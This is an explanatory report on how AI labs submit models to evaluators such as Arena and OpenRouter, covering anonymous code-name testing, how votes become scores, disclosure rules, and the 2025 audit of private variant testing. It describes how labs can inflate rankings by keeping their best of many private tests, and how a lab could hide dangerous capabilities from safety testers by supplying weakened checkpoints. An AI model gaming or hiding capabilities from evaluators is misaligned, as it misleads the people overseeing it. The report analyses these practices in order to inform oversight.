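# How AI labs submit models to outside evaluators: anonymous tests, selective results and disclosure rules

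## Who tests AI models, and what labs decide before a test

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Labs, the companies and institutes that develop AI models, run many evaluations themselves. They also submit models to outside evaluators, organisations that test models for a public ranking or a safety assessment. Buyers, journalists, investors and governments rely on the outside results because a lab has a reason to grade its own product well.

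A lab seldom has just one model to submit. It saves copies of the model at different points in training, called checkpoints, and may turn a late checkpoint into several variants that differ in tone, answer length or how long they reason before replying. The lab usually chooses which of these the evaluator sees. An evaluator can carefully test every model it receives and still publish a misleading score if the lab sent ten variants and the public sees only the highest result, which is partly due to luck.

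### Three kinds of evaluator

The best-known voting site is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, called Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, and announced its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. On 22 November 2026, the site's main ranking, for text, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

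There is no answer key, so the ranking measures which answers people prefer, and those are not always correct. But *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the site's founders described the method, found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The questions also keep changing, which makes it hard for a lab to train a model on the test in advance. In June 2025 LMArena said that around 70% of each month's questions were new.

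**Fixed tests run by an outsider.** A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually with known answers, given to every model in the same form. Artificial Analysis, a company, and Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, run benchmarks on models from many labs and publish the scores. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and check but, as Chiang and colleagues point out, the questions can leak into later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Scores also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings the evaluator uses to run the model.

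**Safety evaluators.** METR, a non-profit, tests how far AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests, among other things, whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Both mainly produce written assessments rather than rankings. They do much of their work before a model's release, when the public has no access to the model and so cannot repeat the tests.

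### The four decisions

Before the public sees a result, someone has decided which variant of the model the evaluator tests, what name it is tested under, how many attempts the lab gets, and whether to publish the result. An attempt may be a second test of the same model or a test of another variant. The table shows who usually makes each decision.

| Decision | Voting site (Arena) | Fixed test of a released model (Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI) | Safety test before release (METR, government institutes) |
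| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which variant | Lab | Evaluator, from the versions the lab offers to the public | Lab |
| Under what name | Code name before release, public name afterwards | Public name | Evaluator knows whose model it is |
| How many attempts | Lab, within the site's capacity | Evaluator | Lab sets how many versions and how much time; evaluator decides how to use them |
| Whether the result comes out | Lab before release, Arena afterwards | Evaluator | Depends on the agreement between the two |

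The fixed-test column is the simplest. Once a lab sells access to a model, anyone can buy it, run the test as often as their budget allows and publish the results. The lab still has some influence because it decides which versions and settings to sell. It has more when it grants early access to an unreleased model, because the evaluator tests whatever the lab provides. Labs also run the same benchmarks themselves and announce the scores, in which case they make all four decisions.

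Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets different rules for unreleased and public models. A lab can test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The test runs until the model has enough votes for a stable rating, at least 1,000 and typically more, or until the lab withdraws it. Arena then gives the result to the lab privately and takes the model off the site. A lab may test multiple unreleased variants, "subject to our system's constraints", but the rules don't give a number. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

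A lab can't suppress the score of a model it releases, but it can choose which model to release. If it tests five variants privately and releases one, the ranking shows only that model's score, and the other four scores are known only to the lab and Arena. By April 2025, LMArena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

There are good reasons to test models under code names. Labs already try many versions before a launch, and Arena's *FAQ* says the tests open that process to ordinary users, whose votes can influence which version goes forward. A lab that learns from these users that a version is long-winded can fix it before millions of people use it. The practice becomes a problem when the score used to choose a version is also published as the measure of its performance.

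A lab has the most leverage over safety evaluators before it releases a model, because evaluators can't get access to it from anyone else. The lab chooses which checkpoint they test and how long they have access, and a contract or less formal agreement governs what they may publish.

### How votes become an Arena score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, explains that ranking models by how often they win votes fails because a plain win rate does not account for the strength of the opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against the best.

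Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each AI model one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal strengths give one half, and the chance climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Nobody observes the strengths directly. A computer searches for the set of numbers, one per model, under which the votes actually cast would have been most probable. Chiang and colleagues also give more weight to votes from pairings that the site shows rarely, so that a model's score does not depend on which opponents the site happened to serve it most often. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count.

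The formula uses only the differences between models' strengths. Adding the same amount to every model's strength would not change any prediction, so an Arena score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the other models on the list.

For publication the site converts the strengths to a more familiar scale. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which puts the scores in the range of chess ratings. In the chess formula 10 takes the place of e, and a lead of d points corresponds to

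P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 50 points therefore means a win rate of about 57%, leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The gaps at the top of the ranking are far smaller. In one snapshot of the text ranking from late 2026, Arena listed two Google models first and second, with 1,526 and 1,522 points. A four-point lead means a win rate of 50.6%, a difference no individual user would notice.

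The difference in scores may not be real. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, and other visitors asking other questions would have produced a slightly different number. LMArena's published ranking code expresses this uncertainty with 95% confidence intervals. If LMArena repeated the whole collection of votes many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score. The method that Chiang and colleagues chose for large samples remains valid even when voters do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

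The leading model's score of 1,526 had an interval of plus or minus 10 points, based on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up's 1,522 had one of plus or minus 5, based on 20,779 votes. Both margins fit a rule of thumb for models that meet opponents of about their own strength, in which the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The margins also confirm that the scores use the chess formula. If the scores were strengths on the e scale multiplied by 400, a 50-point lead would mean a win rate of only 53%, and the margins would be about 24 and 11 points instead of 10 and 5. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the rule gives a margin of about plus or minus 22 points, and halving a margin takes four times as many votes.

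Arena turns the intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst place a model could hold. A model's best place is its rank if its true score is at the top of its interval and every rival's is at the bottom; its worst place is its rank if the reverse is true. The leader's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. The runner-up's reaches 1,527 and that of the third model, from Meta, reaches 1,517, so both could actually be ahead. The fourth model's stops at 1,513, below the leader's minimum. The leader's spread is therefore 1 to 3, which a headline that it "came first" leaves out. The Meta model, at 1,511 plus or minus 6, has a spread of 1 to 8.

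The interval covers only random variation in a single test of a single model. It does not account for a lab running several tests and keeping the best result, and the published margin looks the same whether or not the lab did so.

### What a lab wants from the result

A lab wants a high score on a ranking of abilities. Singh and colleagues describe the site as the de facto standard for comparing models and say it greatly influences the press, the industry and academic research. Benchmarks have affected funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of a long slump in AI funding to poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987, and the field's revival to an image-recognition benchmark in 2012.

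The lab does have some interest in accurate scores. If it uses private tests to choose a product, a score inflated by luck will lead it to release the wrong variant. But an inflated public score does the lab little harm. Labs also have another reason to test often, because Arena gives them conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve their models.

A lab may want a *low* score on a test for dangerous abilities. Several labs have written policies that require stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities, and those safeguards cost money and take time. A low score can mean an earlier release and fewer awkward questions from regulators. To get one, a lab could hand over an early checkpoint, allow the evaluator only a few days, withhold useful tools, or supply a version that refuses dangerous requests, which would hide what the model could do if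 someone got around the refusals. But a lab also has strong reasons to find a real danger before its customers do.

A single cap on the number of tests would help with rankings but do harm in danger testing. Each extra attempt a lab makes at a ranking gives it another chance of a lucky high score, while extra attempts on a danger test make the evaluator more likely to find an ability the model really has.

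### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators have costs to cover, and the labs are natural customers. LMArena, for example, lets anyone read its ranking for free and doesn't pay the visitors who vote. In September 2025 it introduced a commercial service, AI Evaluations, for labs, other businesses and software developers. Customers get detailed analyses based on visitors' votes, samples of the underlying feedback so that they can check the results, and guaranteed delivery dates.

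Arena's chief executive announced in *$100M in eight months* (Angelopoulos) that annualised revenue had passed 100 million dollars by June 2026. Annualised revenue scales up the income of a recent short period to twelve months, so Arena had not necessarily taken in that sum over a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and not by subscription. In October 2026 Arena raised 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion, up from 1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

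Angelopoulos did not say how much of the revenue comes from labs. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, infers from the speed of the growth that early revenue came mainly from a small number of large customers, including leading AI labs. Sacra also says revenue rises with the number of votes and evaluation campaigns a customer buys. If labs are paying partly for private tests of unreleased models, which seems likely, a strict limit on such tests would also limit Arena's sales.

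When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and to keep the public ranking free of commercial influence. It also has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because labs would gain little from topping a ranking that people had stopped believing. But its paying customers include companies whose products it ranks, much as credit rating agencies collect fees from the borrowers they rate. A promise of equal treatment also does not determine how many private tests each lab may run or which scores the public sees.

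## Testing a model under a code name

In the summer of 2025, visitors to LMArena voted on a model called "summit", which was OpenAI's GPT-5. They also voted on "nano-banana", Google's image editor Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Google kept the nickname. Whether a code name makes such a test fairer depends on who it hides the lab's identity from: the people who judge the answers, the evaluator, or the public.

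### Who doesn't know, and what that protects

Users have expectations of familiar brands. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a GeekPark (极客公园) article on the trend of anonymous launches, points out that some people give a well-known lab extra chances while others won't even try its model. It also cites Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. Atallah said that in a 2025 code-name test, OpenRouter and the lab wanted to see how people used and rated the model without knowing who had made it.

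On Arena, the code name adds little to this protection because visitors vote before they see any model's name. It matters after the vote, when the site shows which models competed and a real name would reveal the launch. On OpenRouter, developers pick a model by name, so only the code name hides the brand.

A code name hides the brand imperfectly, because users guess. When a model called Hunter Alpha appeared in March 2026, many users thought it came from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. They were wrong, and anyone who believed it was still judging the model by a brand. Some hosts also drop hints. In *The Elephant is Out of the Bag*, Darko from the coding tool Kilo recalls that Kilo had introduced its anonymous model Elephant as coming from "a prominent open model lab".

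Error messages, the format of message identifiers and the way a model splits text into tokens (the word fragments that models process) can also point to its maker. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes the preparations for an OpenAI test on OpenRouter in April 2025. The engineers wanted to keep the maker secret only long enough for a two-week trial.

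Hiding the lab's name from the evaluator guards against favouritism, because even an evaluator with a fixed set of questions makes judgement calls. GeekPark reports that Serafim Batzoglou, a researcher who ran a reasoning benchmark on another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, needed 551 requests to get 87 usable results because of empty answers and connection errors. Batzoglou couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection was at fault. An evaluator who counts every empty answer as a failure will report a much lower score than one who tries again, and an evaluator who knows which lab made the model might be more willing to try again for a lab it likes or that pays it.

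But an evaluator that doesn't know whose model it has can't count or limit how many tests each lab runs, or confirm a lab's later claim to a code name. Arena sends results to the lab, and OpenRouter has an agreement with it, so both have to know which lab it is. A recent double-blind pilot hid the test questions from the lab and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from the evaluator, but the evaluator still knew which lab it was. It would be simpler for one member of the evaluator's staff to record the lab's name and pass the model to the testers under a label.

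By keeping its name from the public, a lab reveals less about its plans to rivals and can drop a weak version without headlines about a failed product. But users don't know which company receives their prompts, readers can't connect several tests to the same lab, and neither group can hold a company to an advertised claim. OpenRouter introduced Union Alpha in September 2026 as offering "frontier-level performance", but, as AI前线 (AI Frontline) noted in *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, its page gave no benchmark scores to support the phrase.

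### How the 2026 cases ended

The labs behind the best-known anonymous models of 2026 all came forward within about a week.

| Code name | Where | Appeared | Lab came forward | Lab and model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | 6 February | 11 February | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), early GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | 11 March | 18 March | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro |
| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis video ranking | about 7 April | 10 April | Alibaba, HappyHorse-1.0 |
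| Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter | 13 April | 21 April | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter and OpenCode | 20 August | 26 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash |

HappyHorse is the only one of the five that became known through a ranking. Besides its fixed tests, Artificial Analysis runs a site where people compare videos without knowing which models made them. HappyHorse ranked first there for silent video and tied with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 for video with sound, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). The model was still in closed testing and unavailable to the public when Alibaba acknowledged making it. Arena's rules normally exclude models the public can't use from its own ranking.

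According to Blockport's *Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings*, the team behind HappyHorse-1.0 opened a new account on X to say that they belonged to Alibaba, and Alibaba's main account then reposted the message. Without the repost, the only evidence readers would have had was a claim from an unknown account.

The other four cases produced no official score, because OpenRouter measures how much people use a model, not how well it answers. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) now describes the model as an early testing version of GLM-5, and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) says the same of MiMo-V2-Pro. AlgeriaTech says that Healer Alpha, which appeared alongside Hunter Alpha, was another Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2-Omni. OpenRouter's *Elephant Alpha* says that the name changed to Ling-2.6-flash on 21 April.

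Ox Alpha drew the most attention. On 22 August, people were still guessing who had made it. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that the leading theory pointed to Z.ai, while an analysis of how the model split text suggested Microsoft. Four days later, Z.ai announced in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) that it had previewed the model as Ox Alpha, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) confirms this. Z.ai also released the weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported, so outsiders can now test the released model.

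By 25 August, Ox Alpha had processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in seven days on OpenRouter, twice as many as the next model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Yicai Global warns that the figure doesn't measure how many people used the model or how often it succeeded. The model was also free, and OpenCode, a coding agent that offered it, had promised "near-unlimited" use.

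Early test results were no more reliable. GeekPark describes one set of software tasks, widely shared online, in which Ox Alpha passed about 8 out of 10. It later passed around 63% in a larger community test. Luck alone could explain the difference, since a model that passes 63% of such tasks in the long run will pass at least 8 out of 10 about 22% of the time. An anonymous launch makes this kind of exaggeration more likely, because the first small tests are the only evidence anyone has.

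Anonymous testing offers labs publicity as well as honest feedback. GeekPark argues that foreign developers have heard of many Chinese labs but never tried their models, and that a free mystery model gets more of them to click than another company announcement would. In its view, the anonymity has become a form of marketing. That seems right, and it conflicts with the idea of a neutral test, since a lab that wants publicity will prefer to enter a model it already expects to impress.

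Labs have continued to test models under code names. OpenRouter's pages identify Union Alpha as Pareto, from a company called Unbiased, and Space Bunny Alpha as MiniMax M3.1 Flash. OpenRouter's *Stealth* listed another model, Crouton Alpha, on 3 November. Its maker was still anonymous on 8 November, though five days is a normal length of time compared with the other models in the table.

### What happens to users' prompts

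OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026, version of 14 September) gives people free access to anonymous models in exchange for the content they provide. If a model's listing says so, the lab receives and keeps users' full prompts and answers and may use them to train the model. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled code and forbids labs by contract to work out who the users are. But it can't remove what users write about themselves, and the agreement warns that any personal data in a prompt goes to the lab.

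Users must also promise that they hold all the rights and consents needed to share the material, which is hard for a business to do when it can't identify the recipient. The agreement forbids sending health or financial information. Developers quoted by GeekPark say anonymous models rarely fit into a company's formal evaluation, because the model may have disappeared by the time the legal department approves the test.

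The terms vary by model. OpenRouter's pages for Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha all warned that the lab might use prompts to improve the model. For Ox Alpha, the lab kept the prompts but did not train on them. But GeekPark found that OpenCode told its own users that nobody would retain their data, so a developer could read two different policies for the same model in the same week. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenRouter's general terms did not mention a separate agreement for anonymous models until 7 July 2026, after four of the five cases in the table had ended.

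Users may not "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of these models, but the agreement doesn't specify which information is confidential. People openly posted scores for Union Alpha days after the September version appeared. Still, a cautious evaluator would want written permission before publishing a benchmark result.

### Claiming one name out of five

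A lab can reveal that it made a code-named model that scored well and say nothing about one that scored badly. Suppose it enters five variants on a voting site under five unrelated names. All five have a true score of 1,450, and each receives 1,000 votes. Their measured scores are 1,463, 1,455, 1,449, 1,446 and 1,437, differences that are due to chance and well within the margin of error. The lab releases the first variant and announces that its model scored 1,463 in anonymous testing by real users.

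The announcement is true, but 13 points of the model's score are luck. If the site repeated the test, the model would score 1,450 on average. Those 13 points are more than three times the gap between the top two models in the late-2026 snapshot of Arena's text ranking. If the lab had picked one variant in advance and tested only that, its score would have been as likely to fall below 1,450 as above it. Five variants is also a modest number, since the 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena counted 27 private variants from Meta alone.

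If the variants really differ, the claimed score may be roughly right for the released model but misleading about the lab. A customer who sees only the one success out of five attempts might trust the lab's next model more than the lab's record justifies.

How much an outsider can discover depends on the site. On Arena, the lab's four lower scores would stay private. HappyHorse's rank, by contrast, was public while its maker was unknown. In a ranking like that, a reader could see all five scores but couldn't tell that the four lower-scoring models came from the same lab as the winner.

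It is hard to tell how often labs stay silent about a failure. In mid-March 2026 OpenRouter listed 16 code-named models going back to April 2025, and only five of the entries named the model that followed. The other 11 were not necessarily failures. Two had been up for only a few days, and the entry for Pony Alpha still gave no maker a month after Z.ai had claimed it. The August 2025 entry for Horizon Beta describes it as an improved version of Horizon Alpha, which had appeared two days earlier, but doesn't name the lab. News reports are no better as a record, because journalists write about the anonymous models that impress people.

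### When to reveal the lab

OpenRouter's agreement lets a lab ask for its name to be withheld and sets no date by which it must come forward, so the lab may stay anonymous permanently. With that assurance, a lab may show users rougher prototypes and learn about their faults sooner. This is reasonable for a private trial with no published score, but users grant a perpetual licence over their content and may never find out who benefits from it. Where a score will be used in public, permanent secrecy also lets a lab hide any number of bad results without consequence.

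A rule could require labs to disclose a model's code name when they release it. Most labs already do this because they want the credit. The rule would let them keep a model secret until launch, and it would need almost no enforcement. But it wouldn't cover the four variants in the example that the lab doesn't release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of its rules, addresses part of this problem by marking a score as preliminary if the model collected its votes before release, until enough new votes have come in. The new votes should reduce the effect of luck on the winning variant's score, but they don't reveal how many other variants the lab tested.

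When a lab reveals at release which model it tested under a code name, people can also read too much into the earlier tests. OpenRouter describes Polaris Alpha as an early snapshot of GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to minimal, so users' impressions of it are weak evidence about the finished GPT-5.1 at a higher setting.

**After a fixed delay.** The evaluator would identify the lab behind every code name a set time after the test, perhaps 90 days, whether or not the lab had released anything. Clinical trial rules set a similar delay for results. Of the four options, only this one would reveal which labs were behind the unclaimed code names, provided the delay starts when the test ends or the lab withdraws the model. If it started at release, a lab could again avoid disclosure by releasing nothing.

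Labs can fairly object that 90 days is too short for a product planned for next year, and that the press might report a discarded experiment as a failed model. They could also take their tests to a site with a looser rule. The 2026 cases suggest that the burden would often be small, since all five labs came forward within eight days. But those models were close to launch, and labs may need longer for early prototypes. An evaluator could meet part of the objection by publishing the lab's name, the code name and the date but not the score, which would still show readers that the winner was one of five.

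A lab can identify itself to the evaluator at once but not to the public, which is roughly how Arena and OpenRouter work now. The evaluator can then count each lab's tests and reject a false claim to a code name, while the launch stays secret. But the evaluator has to insist on the real name. In July 2025 OpenRouter presented a model called Cypher Alpha as the work of "Cypher Labs", which OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) called a fictional provider. A fictional label does users no harm, but the evaluator's own records need to name the actual company. They should also say who developed the model, because OpenRouter's agreement allows a company to offer one that it has only licensed from someone else.

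If only the evaluator knows from the start which lab made an anonymous model, the public has to trust the evaluator to act on that knowledge, even though it may be earning money from the same labs. For a public ranking, it would be better to also tell readers the lab's name after a fixed delay of a few months at most. Neither rule would help a developer deciding whether to paste a company's code into an anonymous model. That developer needs to know who will receive the code before sending it, and otherwise should use only made-up examples.

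## Private testing on Chatbot Arena: the 2025 audit and Arena's answer

In November 2024, researchers at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, asked the organisers of Chatbot Arena why visitors to the site seemed to see Cohere's model Aya Expanse less often than models from bigger labs. During the exchange, they learned that some labs were privately testing several variants of a model at once. They then began a systematic audit and published it as *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

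Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking. A ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that also has models on the site. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted models. Their interest is a reason to look closely at what they chose to measure, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Tracing code names to labs

The audit covers 243 public models from 42 labs and about two million "battles", in which a visitor compares two answers. Most of this data came from the site's releases, which leave out battles involving private models, so the researchers had to collect their own sample to find the private tests.

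Between January and March 2025, the researchers' script opened 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had almost no effect on the ranking. When a code-named model consistently named one lab, the researchers attributed it to that lab. They did the same with about 500 battles on the vision ranking, which covers models that interpret images.

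| Lab | Private variants on the main ranking | Total with the vision ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 1 each |
| Academic labs | 0 | 0 |

Meta ran its tests shortly before it launched Llama 4. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta, but they add that the lab with 27 variants released one model, which took second place. According to The Decoder, Meta later acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the site. The audit included Cohere's variants to measure how much a lab gains from repeated tests.

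A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. For example, LMArena's experimental systems gave answers that identified them as OpenAI or Google models. A model that another company had built on Meta's freely available weights might also give its name as Llama. Seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, all named "unicorn-engine" plus a number, were identified from only 18 answers in total. Two of those seven were identified from a single answer each.

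The count could also be too low. The researchers couldn't identify 14 private models, including "anonymous-engine-1", although responses from "anonymous-engine-2" identified it as Llama, and they may have missed variants that appeared only briefly. The Logic, a Canadian news site, noted that Cohere Labs corrected its figures for Google after publication. So 27 is a good estimate. LMArena has the exact number, and its published reply did not dispute the estimate.

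A lab with more variants does not necessarily get more votes. In the script's battles, Google's ten variants gave their identity 985 times, and Meta's 27 main-ranking variants did so 623 times. Google therefore seems to have had more battles than Meta with far fewer variants. Capping the number of variants would limit how many scores a lab can choose from, but would not by itself limit how much data the lab collects.

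The script ran for only three months, so the evidence that labs tested multiple variants before then is indirect. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that a lab is unlikely to lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants in parallel. That is plausible, but a lab that frequently releases updates to one model could produce the same pattern.

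### Who received the votes and the data

Besides votes, battles give a lab every question that visitors put to its model, if the lab runs the model on its own servers. When another company hosted the model, the lab had to rely on public data or ask the site for 20% of the data from the model's battles. Testing more private variants also brings in more questions. In Cohere's experiment, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

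Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which the researchers classed as fully open-source based on their licences, received 8.8%. Proprietary models received the remaining 61.4%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had a combined share 68 times that of the leading academic and non-profit labs.

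Labs with more models on the site will collect more data, so these totals don't prove that the site favoured anyone. A better test is how often it showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of the sampled battles. The equivalent peak was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

A model's busiest day is a crude measure of how often the site showed it, because with about 150 battles a day, chance alone will push some days well above the model's usual rate. But this happens to every lab's models and can't explain a tenfold gap. The site did show some models much more often, and LMArena has never denied it.

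In *Hello from LMArena*, LMArena explained that it shows new models more often to get reliable scores quickly, and top-voted models more often because visitors want good answers. The extra votes improve the ranking more for new models, whose scores start with a wide margin of error, than for top-voted ones. Once a leading model's margin is narrow, further votes barely change its score, but its lab continues to receive visitors' questions.

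### Does the data help a lab train for the test?

Chatbot Arena's main defence against cheating is that visitors keep asking new questions. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-question conversations that had reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut a month's questions by about a fifth. Of the questions from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. LMArena's own estimate is that around 70% of each month's questions are fresh, which leaves around 30% that a lab might have seen before.

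To test whether such data is useful, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter base model, the same one Cohere used for its Command models. The training runs had the same length and settings, but the share of training data from Chatbot Arena battles was zero, 30% or 70%. Each version answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that the site's team had built from difficult visitor questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

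| Share of training material from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models trained on Chatbot Arena data did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. So they had become better at the kind of question people ask on the site, or at the kind of answer that wins there, without becoming more knowledgeable in general.

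The paper's much-quoted "112%" is the relative increase in the win rate on ArenaHard, which slightly more than doubled from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes, and that the result is therefore not reliable evidence about the live ranking.

That objection is correct, though limited. Singh and colleagues anticipated it, noting that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But a high correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on such material would gain as much in human votes, because an AI judge may reward stylistic habits that people care less about. The NeurIPS abstract is more careful than the May 2025 version and names ArenaHard as the test on which the gain was measured.

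Still, the effect is too large to be luck. The first and last models' win rates differ by 26 points, and with 500 questions the margin of error on each is about four points. The experiment is good evidence that the site's data helps a model on questions like the site's. Nobody entered the three models in the live ranking, so it is unknown how much the data would raise an Arena score.

### Models that disappeared from battles

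A model that no longer appears in battles stays on the ranking with its old score. The site's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they audited. They call these removals silent because the site hadn't told the labs. The two figures add up to 252, more than the 243 models audited, so at least nine of the "silent" removals must have been on the public list, though the list was still far from complete.

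According to the audit, the site had removed 89% of open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary models. The difference is modest, and the percentages don't account for the models' ages. The site removes older models sooner, so even a neutral rule would remove a larger share of a group with more old models.

Removing models can also affect the scores of those that remain. The ranking method treats wins the same whenever they occur, but visitors' questions change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If D left the site when visitors moved to the second task, B kept its early wins and was never compared with D on the task where D was stronger. As a result,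 B ranked too high and D too low.

The researchers chose those win rates to make the mechanism visible, so the simulation doesn't measure how far the real ranking was off. It does show why readers should put little trust in a comparison between a current model and one that last received votes a year earlier.

### How LMArena replied

LMArena first replied on the social network X, saying it had designed its policy to stop labs from simply reporting their highest test score and that it published only the score of the model a lab released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, pointed out that this did not address the central complaint, since a lab can still test dozens of variants and release only the one with the highest score.

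A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, addressed the accusations one by one. It disputed the size of the gain from repeated testing. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same argument in more technical detail. The reply's other main points concern fairness.

Singh and colleagues called private testing of multiple variants an unstated policy. LMArena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been online since 1 March 2024. The May 2024 version, from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site with a Berkeley laboratory, did disclose private testing. Under it, a lab could test an unreleased model anonymously, withdraw it and receive the rating in private. But the policy described testing only a single model and did not mention that a lab could enter many variants at once, so readers could not have learned from it about tests on the scale of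 Meta's. LMArena effectively conceded this gap by promising to state the rule explicitly in future.

LMArena wrote that any lab could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, as long as the site had capacity, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more. The table of private tests gives some support to the claim about access, since it includes small companies such as Reka and StepFun. Singh and colleagues suspect that only certain labs knew they could submit several variants, because no academic lab had any private tests and Cohere learned of the practice only by asking.

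Settling the matter would require a list of requests and refusals, which neither side has published. Academic labs may not have asked for private tests, since they often have little reason to keep a model secret. But if a lab can learn that it has the right to test privately only by writing to the organisers, that right is of little use to labs that never write.

Private testing also uses votes that could have gone to other labs' models. At the time, LMArena waited for 2,000 votes before it listed a model that it had tested before release. Testing 27 variants to that standard would take about 54,000 votes from unpaid visitors.

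**Cohere ran private tests too.** LMArena said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs like xAI or OpenAI. This shows that the site did not turn Cohere away, but Cohere may not have known about the option earlier. Singh and colleagues say the company had run no private tests before the audit. LMArena's comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two labs with the most private variants in the audit.

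Cohere ran nine private tests, but the researchers' tables list only six private variants from the company. Some of the other three may have run in April, after the script had stopped. If none did, the script missed a third of the tests run by its operators' own company, and it may have missed a similar share from other labs.

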